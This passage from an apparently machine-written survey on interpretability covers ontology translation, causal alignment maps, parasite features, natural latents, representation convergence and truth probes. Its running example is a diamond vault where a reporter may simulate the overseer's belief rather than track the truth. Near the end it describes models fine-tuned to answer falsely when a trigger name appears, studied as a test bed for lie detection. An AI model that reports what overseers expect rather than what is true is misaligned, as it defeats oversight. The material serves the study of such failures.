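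Even networks with random weights instead of trained ones reached over 80%. A third algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50% under every kind of map. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but in the equality experiment only the maps for this third algorithm were hard to learn.

The second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The high-level algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the second sentence repeats the order of the names in the first, and the algorithm uses it to pick the name. Guessing between the two names is right half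 the time.

Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to get the task right at around training step 3,000, but a complex enough map was nearly perfect at every step from the start. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. The most natural explanation is that the alignment map learned the task, using the network's activity as input.

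### Restricting the maps

This leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow any map, success is guaranteed and therefore uninformative. They can restrict the maps, but then the result depends on an assumption about how networks store information, which is one of the things they wanted to find out.

Linear maps are the most common restriction, and several results support them. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance during training, as it should if the maps detect something the model has learned. Geiger and colleagues list successful uses of linear maps on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. They also wrote that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

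But other networks use non-linear representations. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, for example, store each symbol's identity as a vector's direction and its place in the sequence as the vector's size. Sutter and colleagues say they too were inclined to favour linear maps but could not justify this formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

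Simplicity is a more flexible restriction, because researchers can report how complex a map must be to succeed instead of excluding complex maps. In the Pythia experiment, the untrained 410-million-parameter model needed a map of four or eight layers, while the trained model needed only one or two. This suggests that training put something into the network that a simple map can find. Researchers who used simple classifiers to read information from networks argued for years about how to trade accuracy against complexity without settling it. Comparing against an untrained network at least gives the measurement a baseline. But simplicity does little to exclude the human simulator, just as it did little to exclude Newman's jumbles.

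Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalization, arguing that we almost never want to explain one fixed set of behaviours. If a child has learned the three-gate algorithm from shapes and faces, we expect her to succeed with arrows that point up or down. A good map should help predict such behaviour, and it will probably do so only if its variables are native to how the system works. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that linear maps help predict how language models handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

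One of the Pythia experiments supports this. In the main tests, the same names could appear in both training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even their non-linear map found no alignment for the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still found a perfect alignment, and a linear map did reasonably well. This check distinguished more sharply than any other in the study between a model that had learned the task and one that had not.

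However, generalization tests depend on the choice of new cases. The hand-built network makes no errors on 0s and 1s. On arbitrary numbers, it fails whenever the numbers in both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other. A researcher who tested only moderate numbers would miss these errors.

### Parasite features

Linear maps have a weakness too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a linear map passes the causal test by joining two unrelated parts of a network.

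Their thought experiment starts with a language model that changes the verb according to whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, with no connections to later parts of the network. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, and gender has no influence on its verbs.

Suppose the gender unit is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that another direction in the same layer controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". A linear map can define two new variables, u = gender and w = verb − gender. For a sentence about a man, u is −1 and w is 0. We replace u with its value from a sentence about a woman, which is 1, and leave w at 0. Converting back gives a verb value of w + u = 1, so the model writes "are". The map created this connection between gender and the verb, but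 the intervention makes it look as though gender decides between "is" and "are". The paper gets the same effect with a slightly different map, which uses a single direction halfway between the two.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a combination of a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, and a steering direction, which changes the output. In experiments on pretrained models, distributed alignment search found such features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The networks also contained odd steering directions that make parasite features easier to form, such as one that adds a constant to the result of a sum.

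Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A parasite feature combines a direction that carries the information with a different direction that the system uses, so it appears to satisfy the first two conditions although no single part of the network satisfies both.

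An obvious check is to change only the discriminative direction. In the thought experiment, this would have no effect because the gender unit is inert. But in real networks such directions are rarely completely inert, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues concede that it is hard to define what it means for two directions to operate independently.

### When two interpretations are the same

If several interpretations pass the test for one network, they may be rivals or different ways of writing the same thing. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, build on earlier work that found a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and the parts of networks that carry them out. They propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

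Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so one method estimates by sampling whether two networks have equivalent interpretations. It makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into another's. If the two networks share an interpretation, a variant of the first should be as close to the second network as to the first. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 if this measure can't distinguish the two groups of variants and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

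They tested this on a task with known solutions, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task with the two names, congruity was 0.73 among Pythia models, 0.92 among GPT-2 models, and 0.13 between the two families, in line with earlier findings that the families solve the task differently.

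This method compares networks without requiring researchers to specify the networks' algorithms, which could be useful after retraining. Low congruity between the old and new versions of a predictor would warn researchers that their translation of "diamond" may no longer apply. High congruity would not show that the original translation was right. The method also measures similarity with linear transformations and requires knowing which components matter, so it relies on some of the assumptions it might have helped to test.

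### How much the causal test excludes

Causal constraints rule out a lot when the map is fixed in advance, as in the small vault, where only the lattice passed. But if researchers also search for the map, the constraints alone rule out almost nothing, so the evidence has to come from how simple the map is and how well it works on cases it wasn't trained on.

Parasite features can also arise in the diamond example. Suppose m1 and m3 sit in the same layer of the predictor, and that the predictor computes the footage from m1. A linear map can define u = m3 and w = m1 − m3. On an ordinary day both m1 and m3 are 1, so w is 0. If we hold w fixed and replace u with its value from a clumsy theft, which is 0, then m1 = u + w also becomes 0, and the diamond disappears from the predicted footage. The variable u therefore passes the causal test, but a reporter that reads it reports only the inspector's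 verdict, so the reporter is a human simulator.

A theft with replayed footage would expose it, since m1 is then 0 while m3 is still 1. If we move u from that case into an ordinary day, nothing changes, although the true value of "the diamond is there" has changed from yes to no. But someone has to know the diamond was gone to count this as a failure. If the people who write down the expected results also trust the footage, they will expect no change, and the test will favour u over m1.

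## Conditions under which a translation must exist

Causal tests check whether a proposed translation fails. Other researchers have asked when a translation must exist, whatever variables the machine ends up with. Guaranteeing that one exists requires strong premises, because Newman's objection shows that structure alone determines very little.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models assign the same probabilities to two observables, X1 and X2, but may explain them with very different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants to know when Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine hers, whichever latent he uses. Here, Alice represents the human asking a question and Bob represents the AI.

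The answer rests on two definitions:

- A latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if, once we know Λ, learning X1 tells us nothing more about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ). For example, the bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls.
- A latent Λ′ is redundant over X1 and X2 if either one alone is enough to work it out, so that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. For example, we can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of a photograph of its frame.

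A natural latent is one that does both.

The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose instead that, given some value λ of the mediator, Λ′ could be either a or b, each with positive probability. Redundancy means that f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal Λ′, so given λ, f1(X1) = a and f2(X2) = b would each have positive probability. Mediation makes X1 and X2 independent given λ, so both would hold at once with positive probability. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) always agree, so λ must determine Λ′.

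This argument also explains why Alice and Bob have to agree about the observations. The forbidden clash is between X1 and X2, and if Alice's model rules it out, Bob's must too.

The full theorem assumes that the two agents give X1 and X2 the same probabilities, and that each agent's latent mediates between X1 and X2. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" half follows from the argument above. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob may use X1 as his latent. X1 mediates trivially, because once we know it there is nothing left to learn about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could also have chosen X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 too, and it therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

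Here the existence of a bridge law follows from facts about the observations and how each side explains them, rather than being an extra premise. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, which gives the "if and only if" link that Kemeny and Oppenheim wanted. To answer a person's question, it is enough that the person's concept is redundant and the machine's latent mediates.

### Gases and coins

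Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. In a box of gas at equilibrium, let X1 and X2 be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions. The temperature can be calculated from either one using the bridge law E = (3/2)kT. A cubic millimetre of the gas in the earlier derivation holds about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ molecules. The mean energy of that many molecules typically differs from the long-run average by about five parts in a billion, so at 300 kelvin the calculated temperature is off by less than two millionths of a kelvin.

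In a box of gas at equilibrium, either of two separate regions indicates the temperature. Once we know the temperature, learning the state of one region gives us practically no further information about the other, because collisions scramble any other details the two might have shared. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent. Suppose a machine models the same gas with variables that no physicist would recognise, but that account for everything the two regions have in common. The temperature must then be very nearly a function of those variables. This is no longer guaranteed if somebody heats one end of the box, because the regions no longer indicate the same temperature.

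The coin example shows how the error bound works. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The first batch's median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch's median differs from it a little under 2% of the time.

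Wentworth and Lorell measure such shortfalls in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about who won the first. Most of this comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up roughly 6% of the possibilities. In the approximate version of the theorem, the error is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Here the mediation error is 0 and the redundancy error is 0.058, so the bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own winner exactly, and a proof that uses this fact lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

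A machine that tracks a coin's exact bias can answer whether the coin usually lands heads, but a machine that records only "usually heads" cannot determine the bias, since biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both fit that record.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Often no natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observation alone and the observations are independent given that quantity. The heights of two brothers don't meet this condition. They are correlated, and the parents' genes largely mediate between them, but those genes can't be computed from either height alone. If a person's concept is more like the genes than the temperature, the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

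A worse difficulty is that, when the variables are sensor readings, the guarantee that a translation exists covers the questions people least need to ask. If a concept is redundant over the sensors, people can read it off any one of them without help from the machine's internal state. In the vault example, X1 is the footage and X2 is the weight reading. "The diamond is there" is redundant over these two if each alone reveals whether it is true, as each does on ordinary days and in clumsy thefts. This fails when a thief replays old footage, because the two disagree, and when a thief leaves a glass copy of the same weight, because they agree and are both wrong.

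Tolerating small errors does not avoid this problem. Suppose the diamond is gone on one in a thousand of the nights when the image shows it. The image then leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, a fifth of the error in Carol's example. By this measure the concept is an excellent approximate latent, but all of the error falls on the nights when somebody has stolen the diamond.

A better choice of X1 and X2 might be the two halves of the stone. Either half is enough to determine whether the stone is a diamond, and given that it is, the vibration of atoms at one end gives little information about the vibration at the other. "This stone is a diamond" is therefore plausibly a natural latent over the halves. But the person and the machine would first have to agree on how to divide the world into these parts, and someone would have to find the parts in the machine model. Lewis's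 method had the same difficulty with "stone" and "removes".

The other assumptions are demanding too. Wentworth and Lorell require the person and the predictor to agree only about X1 and X2, but even that is hard to satisfy when people want the predictor because it predicts better than they do. A person who has never heard of replayed footage will give a different probability than the predictor to "the image shows a diamond and the scale does not".

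The machine's latent also has to account for everything that X1 and X2 have in common. If all of a network's information passes through one layer, that layer's whole state may meet this condition. But the function the theorem guarantees then takes thousands of numbers as input, and the theorem doesn't limit its complexity. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have the hard task of finding out which words refer to which latents.

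### Translating with a matrix

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, limit the complexity of the translation from the start. They address the problem that people who rate an AI's behaviour may be wrong about what it did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters watching the video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose to model what the rater believes. If designers know that she thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can count her approval in favour of grasping.

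They describe events with lists of feature strengths. For a course of events ξ, the list λ(ξ) gives the strength of each feature the person cares about. For an observation o, the list ε(o) gives the strengths that the person believes in after seeing o. A second pair, λ̂ and ε̂, does the same with another set of features, such as a machine's. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ with

Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every possible course of events ξ.

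It is belief-compatible if Ψ ε̂(o) = ε(o) also holds for every observation o.

The small vault is an example of how such a matrix works. The machine's features are m1 (lattice), m2 (image), m3 (inspector's verdict) and m4 (weight reading). Suppose the person has two features, "the diamond is there" and "the picture shows a diamond that is gone".

| Situation | m1, m2, m3, m4 | The diamond is there | The picture shows a diamond that is gone |
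|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A clumsy theft in plain view | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A thief leaves a glass copy | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A thief replays old footage | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Somebody blanks the camera, diamond untouched | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the first four rows, this matrix is a linear ontology translation:

Ψ = [ 1 0 0 0 ; −1 1 0 0 ]

The first row of the matrix copies m1 and the second computes m2 − m1. For the blanked camera, the second row gives −1 where the person would say 0. No other weights can fix this. The machine's list for the blanked camera equals its list for an ordinary day minus its list for the replayed footage, so any matrix that matches the person's answers of 0 and 1 for those two situations must give 0 − 1 = −1 for the blanked camera. In general, a linear translation exists exactly when every linear relation among the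 machine's lists also holds among the person's lists.

Lang and Forré say that one model covers another if it can reproduce every scoring of events and of observations that the other can express by giving a value to each of its features. When people might attach any values to their features, a belief-compatible linear translation exists if and only if the machine's model covers the person's. Even when nobody can list the person's features, a covering model that also leaves no ambiguity lets designers work out from the ratings how the person would score every course of events.

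Belief-compatibility matters for the two reporters from the vault story. Suppose a thief has left the glass copy, and the rater, who sees only the footage, believes it is an ordinary day. In the machine's features, the facts are (0, 1, 1, 1) and her belief is (1, 1, 1, 1). The matrix turns the facts into (0, 1), which is the truth, and her belief into (1, 0), which is what she would say. The same matrix therefore gives the direct translator's answer when applied to the facts and the human simulator's when applied to her belief, so designers who confuse the two inputs will get the wrong answer from a correct matrix.

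Lang and Forré see a hopeful sign in sparse autoencoders, which map the internal activity of language models linearly onto features that people can often interpret. They offer only a preliminary proposal for building a covering model from such networks. But the existence of a matrix is weak evidence when there are few cases to fit. If a layer has 4,096 units and researchers have labelled 1,000 scenes, there will usually be a matrix that fits any set of labels, including random ones.

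### Do separately trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect many systems to arrive at the same latents. A natural latent contains the least information that accounts for everything two observations share, so a system that must predict one observation from the other through a narrow channel would plausibly use it. They present this as an intuition, not a theorem. It fits an empirical claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three co-authors proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text.

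The evidence was that measures of similarity between models' representations rose with capability. Some measures compare whole representations, and others compare neighbourhoods. To compute one neighbourhood measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, researchers take a set of captioned pictures, find each picture's k nearest neighbours in a vision model and each caption's k nearest neighbours in a language model, and report the average overlap.

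In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that network size alone inflates similarity scores. Wide layers score above zero on many whole-representation measures even when the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Gröger, Wen and Brbić correct for this by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions many times, repeating the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers, and counting only the similarity that exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

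They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. For linear CKA, which compares whole representations, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks came to agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

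In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that this comparison had failed to separate two differences, whether a measure is local or global and whether it uses relations or distances. They added a global measure that ignores distances. It joins each network's items by the shortest set of links that connects them all, then scores two networks by the proportion of links they share. All 204 pairs agreed more than would be expected by chance. They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the networks, with τ controlling how strict this was. The table shows how much of the agreement remained.

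| Strictness τ | Weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10% | Agreement left, neighbours | Agreement left, connecting links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule can only lower the score, so the drop is less telling than the fact that the score also rose less steeply with model size as the rule tightened. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and text models.

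When two networks share neighbourhoods, a label that is right for one scene will often be right for nearby scenes in both. But a boundary drawn at a given distance in one network may fall elsewhere in the other. Footage of a diamond and footage of a perfect copy are neighbours in any network that learned from pictures, so this kind of convergence does not help separate them.

There are also doubts about what the convergence means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that without some criterion for what a representation is about, the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlation for genuine representation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, and its findings challenge the assumption that models with similar representations also reason alike. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World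 Models* (2026), researchers have hardly examined whether networks converge in how they model the effects of actions, which the network in the vault story also models. All these tests compare networks with each other, so they don't directly measure how well a network matches a person.

### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

If two representations are similar enough, it should be possible to translate between them without matched examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with text embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent passages of text. Two models give the same sentence quite different numbers. The researchers trained a translator called vec2vec on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another.

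With no correct answers available, the translator was trained to meet four indirect requirements. A second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones. Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return the original. Encoding an embedding and decoding it into its own space should also return the original. Passages with similar embeddings before translation should still have similar embeddings afterward.

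The translator was tested on new passages, and a translation counted as correct if it was closer to the right embedding than to any of the other 8,191 in the batch. Across 20 combinations of models, the translator was correct for 82% to 100% of passages. Six of these combinations are weak tests, because the models were so alike that their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. The translator's success rate covered the same range in the other 14, where untranslated embeddings almost never matched.

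The translator, trained on search queries and Wikipedia answers, did well on tweets for most pairs of models, but on medical records its accuracy fell to 1% for one pair. The translated records still pointed in nearly the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to their targets (1 would be a perfect match). Because medical records resemble one another, a translation can be roughly right for all of them and still be too imprecise to tell them apart. A translation could fail in the same way on the question of whether one particular diamond is genuine.

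Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, reports matching or exceeding the original vec2vec with a much simpler method, using 60,000 samples instead of two million. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters, then pairs the clusters across models so that the similarities among them match as closely as possible. It fits a linear map, close to a rotation, to this pairing and refines it step by step.

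This method matches embeddings by structure alone. Newman's objection doesn't apply because the relation is given, as a similarity between embeddings that anyone can compute. But the method needs a large set of embeddings on each side, and nobody has one for a person's concepts. A language model could stand in for the person, but Jha and colleagues conjecture convergence only for networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, which excludes a predictor trained on camera footage.

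### Writing the variables in words

Designers could also try to make a translation unnecessary, as in the Scientist AI that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). This system would explain the world instead of acting in it. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and a second part uses those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities. If the theories' hidden variables are statements in ordinary language, each with a probability of being true, then "the diamond is in the vault" can be one of the variables. The question and the model then use the same words, as in Nagel's homogeneous reductions.

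Using the same words does not guarantee the same meaning. A trained network still has to assign the probability, and training determines what that probability tracks. If the network learns to give high probabilities to sentences that people write, its probability for "the diamond is there" will track whether an inspector would write that sentence. The probability is then m3 labeled as m1, and the network is again a human simulator, but one that is easier to trust.

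Designers can reduce this risk by treating what people write as evidence. The training data would then contain "the inspector wrote that the diamond is there" as an observed fact, while "the diamond is there" would be a hidden statement that has to help explain the report, the footage and the weight reading together. In the small vault, m1 explains them best because it is the common cause of the other three on ordinary days. This gives the hidden statement a detailed role, much as in Lewis's method, because human writing connects diamonds to jewellers, scratches, insurance and theft.

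The role has to be specific enough, however. Suppose the system contains two statements, "a diamond is there" and "something that looks and weighs like a diamond is there". If the training data include no glass copies, the two are true in the same scenes, and the network could swap the numbers attached to the two sentences without losing accuracy on any of those scenes. General knowledge about glass and diamonds would help only if the network connected it correctly to this vault's sensors.

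The network that estimates the probabilities may also use latent knowledge that it never expresses in a statement. Designers could prevent this by requiring every prediction to be based only on the statements, but this would make predictions less accurate wherever the best predictor relies on something that has no name in any human language.

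## Identity and mere correlation: how translations fail on new cases

A translation can fit every labelled scene because the human term and the condition in the machine's model concern the same thing, or because two different things happened to occur together in those scenes. Philosophers have long argued about whether a bridge law must state an identity or only a correlation, mostly in debates about the mind and the brain. The difference matters to someone questioning a machine because a translation that relies on a correlation can give wrong answers in situations unlike the training data.

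### Four strengths of bridge law

A bridge law of the form "A if and only if B" can hold in four ways, each stronger than the one before.

- A and B are coextensive in every case observed so far. In the vault, "the diamond is there" and "the image shows a diamond" agree on every day without tampering.
- A and B are coextensive by law, so the laws of nature rule out one without the other.
- A and B are identical, as the morning star and the evening star are both Venus.
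- "A if and only if B" is true by meaning, as "a widow is a woman whose spouse has died" is.

Hardly anyone thinks a reduction needs the last of these. Esfeld and colleagues require only that a bridge law hold in every possible world where the laws of both theories hold, which excludes links that have merely held so far. The dispute is about whether lawful coextension is enough or whether the two sides must be identical.

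### Do only identities explain?

In 1967 Lawrence Sklar gave an example of a lawful link that reduces nothing. According to the Wiedemann-Franz law, the thermal conductivity of a metal divided by its electrical conductivity is proportional to the temperature, with nearly the same constant for every metal. For copper at room temperature, the law predicts a thermal conductivity of about 430 watts per metre per kelvin, and the measured value is about 400. Someone could add this law as a bridge to a theory of electrical conduction and derive facts about heat conduction. But conducting heat is different from conducting electricity, and the derivation doesn't explain why the two go together.

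Metals that conduct heat well also conduct electricity well, because the same electrons carry both heat and charge. Diamond has almost no free electrons and carries heat through vibrations of its lattice, so it conducts heat several times better than copper but barely conducts electricity. A machine that had learned from metals to translate "conducts heat well" as "conducts electricity well" would be badly wrong about diamond.

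In 1972 Robert Causey proposed a criterion for when a correlation is an identity. If experiments have established that A occurs exactly when B does, he claimed, then A and B are identical if and only if the correlation does not require a causal explanation. For example, nothing causes the morning star to be where the evening star is, because both are Venus. Jaegwon Kim raised a similar point against Nagel's model. If pain and the firing of C-fibres are only correlated, a derivation that uses the correlation as a premise assumes what people wanted explained, namely why this brain state comes with pain and not with an itch.

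McCauley (1981), in *Hypothetical Identities and Ontological Economizing*, found Causey's criterion hard to use. To apply it, a scientist has to know that no one will ever explain the correlation, and science regularly explains things that once seemed inexplicable. Causey's practical advice was to wait until a science has matured and then treat the links that still resist explanation as identities. Ager, Aronson and Weingard also accused Causey of arguing in a circle, because he used the identities to carry out the reduction and the reduction to support the identities. McCauley thought they had misread the criterion, which was meant to distinguish identities from correlations, not to prove them. But he agreed that Causey needed to explain how scientists justify identities.

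In his own account, scientists often propose an identity between A and B early, as a hypothesis, and keep it until the evidence clearly turns against it. The proposal is useful because it is risky. Anything true of A has to be true of B, so researchers can test the identity by checking whether the causal properties they have established for one also hold for the other.

Other philosophers deny that reduction needs identities. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends Nagel's model and argues that its alleged difficulties either disappear on inspection or are open philosophical questions that don't refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the three of them and Colin Klein among those who require less than identity from bridge laws. *Nagel on reduction* defends Nagel's tolerance about the form and status of these links. Correlations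 can also be useful. Tešić's *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction* examines a Bayesian analysis in which Dizadji-Bahmani and his co-authors argued that once scientists have reduced one theory to another, evidence for the reducing theory also supports the reduced one.

Much of the demand for identities comes from the philosophy of mind. A dualist, who thinks that minds and bodies are distinct, can accept that pain and C-fibre firing always occur together, so a physicalist has to claim that they are identical. This dispute doesn't matter to someone asking about a diamond. If the laws of nature guarantee that B holds exactly when A does, a machine that checks B will be right about A in every case that can physically occur. Clarke argues that such a correlation may amount to an identity anyway, because if a property is nothing more than its causal powers, two properties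 that necessarily occur together are the same property.

So the reply to Sklar and Causey seems right as far as answering questions goes, but their demand for an explanation is still useful in practice. The image agrees with the diamond because light from the stone reaches the camera and the camera's signal reaches the screen unaltered. Each step in that explanation is a place where a thief can interfere. No such causal chain connects "the diamond is there" with "a diamond's lattice is on the pedestal".

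The variable m1 is a number in a computer, and it matches the lattice only as far as the predictor is accurate. What the person asks about may be identical to what m1 stands for, but m1 itself can only be correlated with the world.

### A thousand ordinary scenes and fifty others

Suppose researchers label 1,000 scenes from the vault, 700 of ordinary days and 300 of clumsy thefts. The lattice (m1) and the image (m2) agree in all of them. The researchers then collect 50 scenes with a tampered camera. In 40 of these a thief takes the diamond and replays old footage, and in the other 10 somebody blanks the camera and leaves the diamond alone. The inspector (m3) still trusts the picture, and the weight sensor (m4) works normally.

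| Rule for answering "yes" | Correct in 1,000 training scenes | Correct in 50 tampered scenes | Correct overall | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 is 1 (lattice) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| m2 is 1 (image) | 100% | 0% | 95.2% | 40 |
| m3 is 1 (inspector's verdict) | 100% | 0% | 95.2% | 40 |
| m4 is 1 (weight reading) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All four are 1 | 100% | 80% | 99.0% | 0 |

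On the two sets combined, the image scores 95.2% and looks like a good translation, although it gives the wrong answer in every tampered scene. The weight reading gets a perfect score only because the 50 scenes include no glass copies or unplugged sensors. Testing on new cases rules out only the correlations that those cases break.

The 1,000 agreements are some evidence that m1 and m2 rarely disagree. If they disagreed in at least 0.3% of such scenes, the chance of drawing 1,000 without a disagreement would be at most 5%. But this bound applies only to the training distribution, the range of cases the researchers drew from, and even there it is compatible with tampering on one night in every thousand.

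Relying on the translation can also make the correlation fail more often. If a search program picks plans by whether a translation that reads the camera image answers "yes", it can end up choosing plans that tamper with the camera.

Predictions about interventions can separate m1 from m2 without any labelled cases of tampering. If "the diamond is there" were identical with "the image shows a diamond", anything that caused one would cause the other. Feeding an old picture into the camera after a clumsy theft would then put a diamond back on the pedestal, and the weight sensor would register it. In the machine model the weight reading stays at 0, so the image fails as a translation, as it did in the causal test on an ordinary day.

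This test needs only an ordinary scene and the common belief that pictures don't create stones. But it assumes that researchers already know which condition in the machine model corresponds to feeding the camera a picture. A flexible enough alignment map can also produce a false pass.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers looking for truth inside language models have run into the same problem with real data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on a model's internal activity, using sentences labelled true or false on subjects such as companies and scientific facts. Such probes had done well on sentences like those in their training data, but when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated sentences ("X is not Y"), accuracy fell to around chance.

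Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They modelled the network's activity on a sentence as

a = μ + τt_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average activity for sentences on that subject, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a direction in the network's activity that tracks truth in general. The vector t_P also tracks truth, but with the opposite sign for negated sentences.

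If every training sentence is affirmative, p is always 1, and the two directions only ever appear added together. They are coextensive in the training data, just as m1 and m2 are. A probe that reads along t_G + t_P gives a sentence, after subtracting μ and assuming that the two directions are at right angles, the score

τ(|t_G|² + p|t_P|²).

The score always has the right sign on affirmative sentences. But if t_G and t_P have lengths 1 and 1.2, an affirmative sentence scores 2.44τ and a negated one scores −0.44τ, so the probe is wrong about every negated sentence. Adding negated sentences to the training data lets researchers separate the two directions. With this correction, Bürger and his co-authors reported 94% accuracy in telling simple true statements from false ones. The correction worked because somebody had already noticed that the correlation failed on negated sentences.

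### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023) deliberately built cases that separate the truth from a model's answer. They fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The truth and the answer the model is about to give always agree in prompts without Bob but differ in prompts with Bob, so a probe trained only on prompts without Bob must have learned to track one or the other.

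The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between the model's scores in truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the model's own answers scored 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.5 with Bob in the prompt, such a probe would score about 0.90 on Bob's questions. On questions harder than those used in training, the best probes recovered 75% of the gap. Probes on the middle layers worked best.

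This is good evidence that a translation can follow the truth when the model's output differs from it. But the quirky models had an advantage over the vault's predictor, which nobody trained to answer questions about diamonds. The quirky models had to produce the right answer in every prompt without Bob, which favored computing it in a form that a simple probe could find.

Mallen and colleagues also compared a model's internal activity on new prompts with its activity on trusted ones, and raised an alarm when the two looked different. This detected the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. Such an alarm can warn the questioner that the current case may differ from those on which the translation was checked, but it doesn't extend the translation to new cases.

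### Probes since 2025

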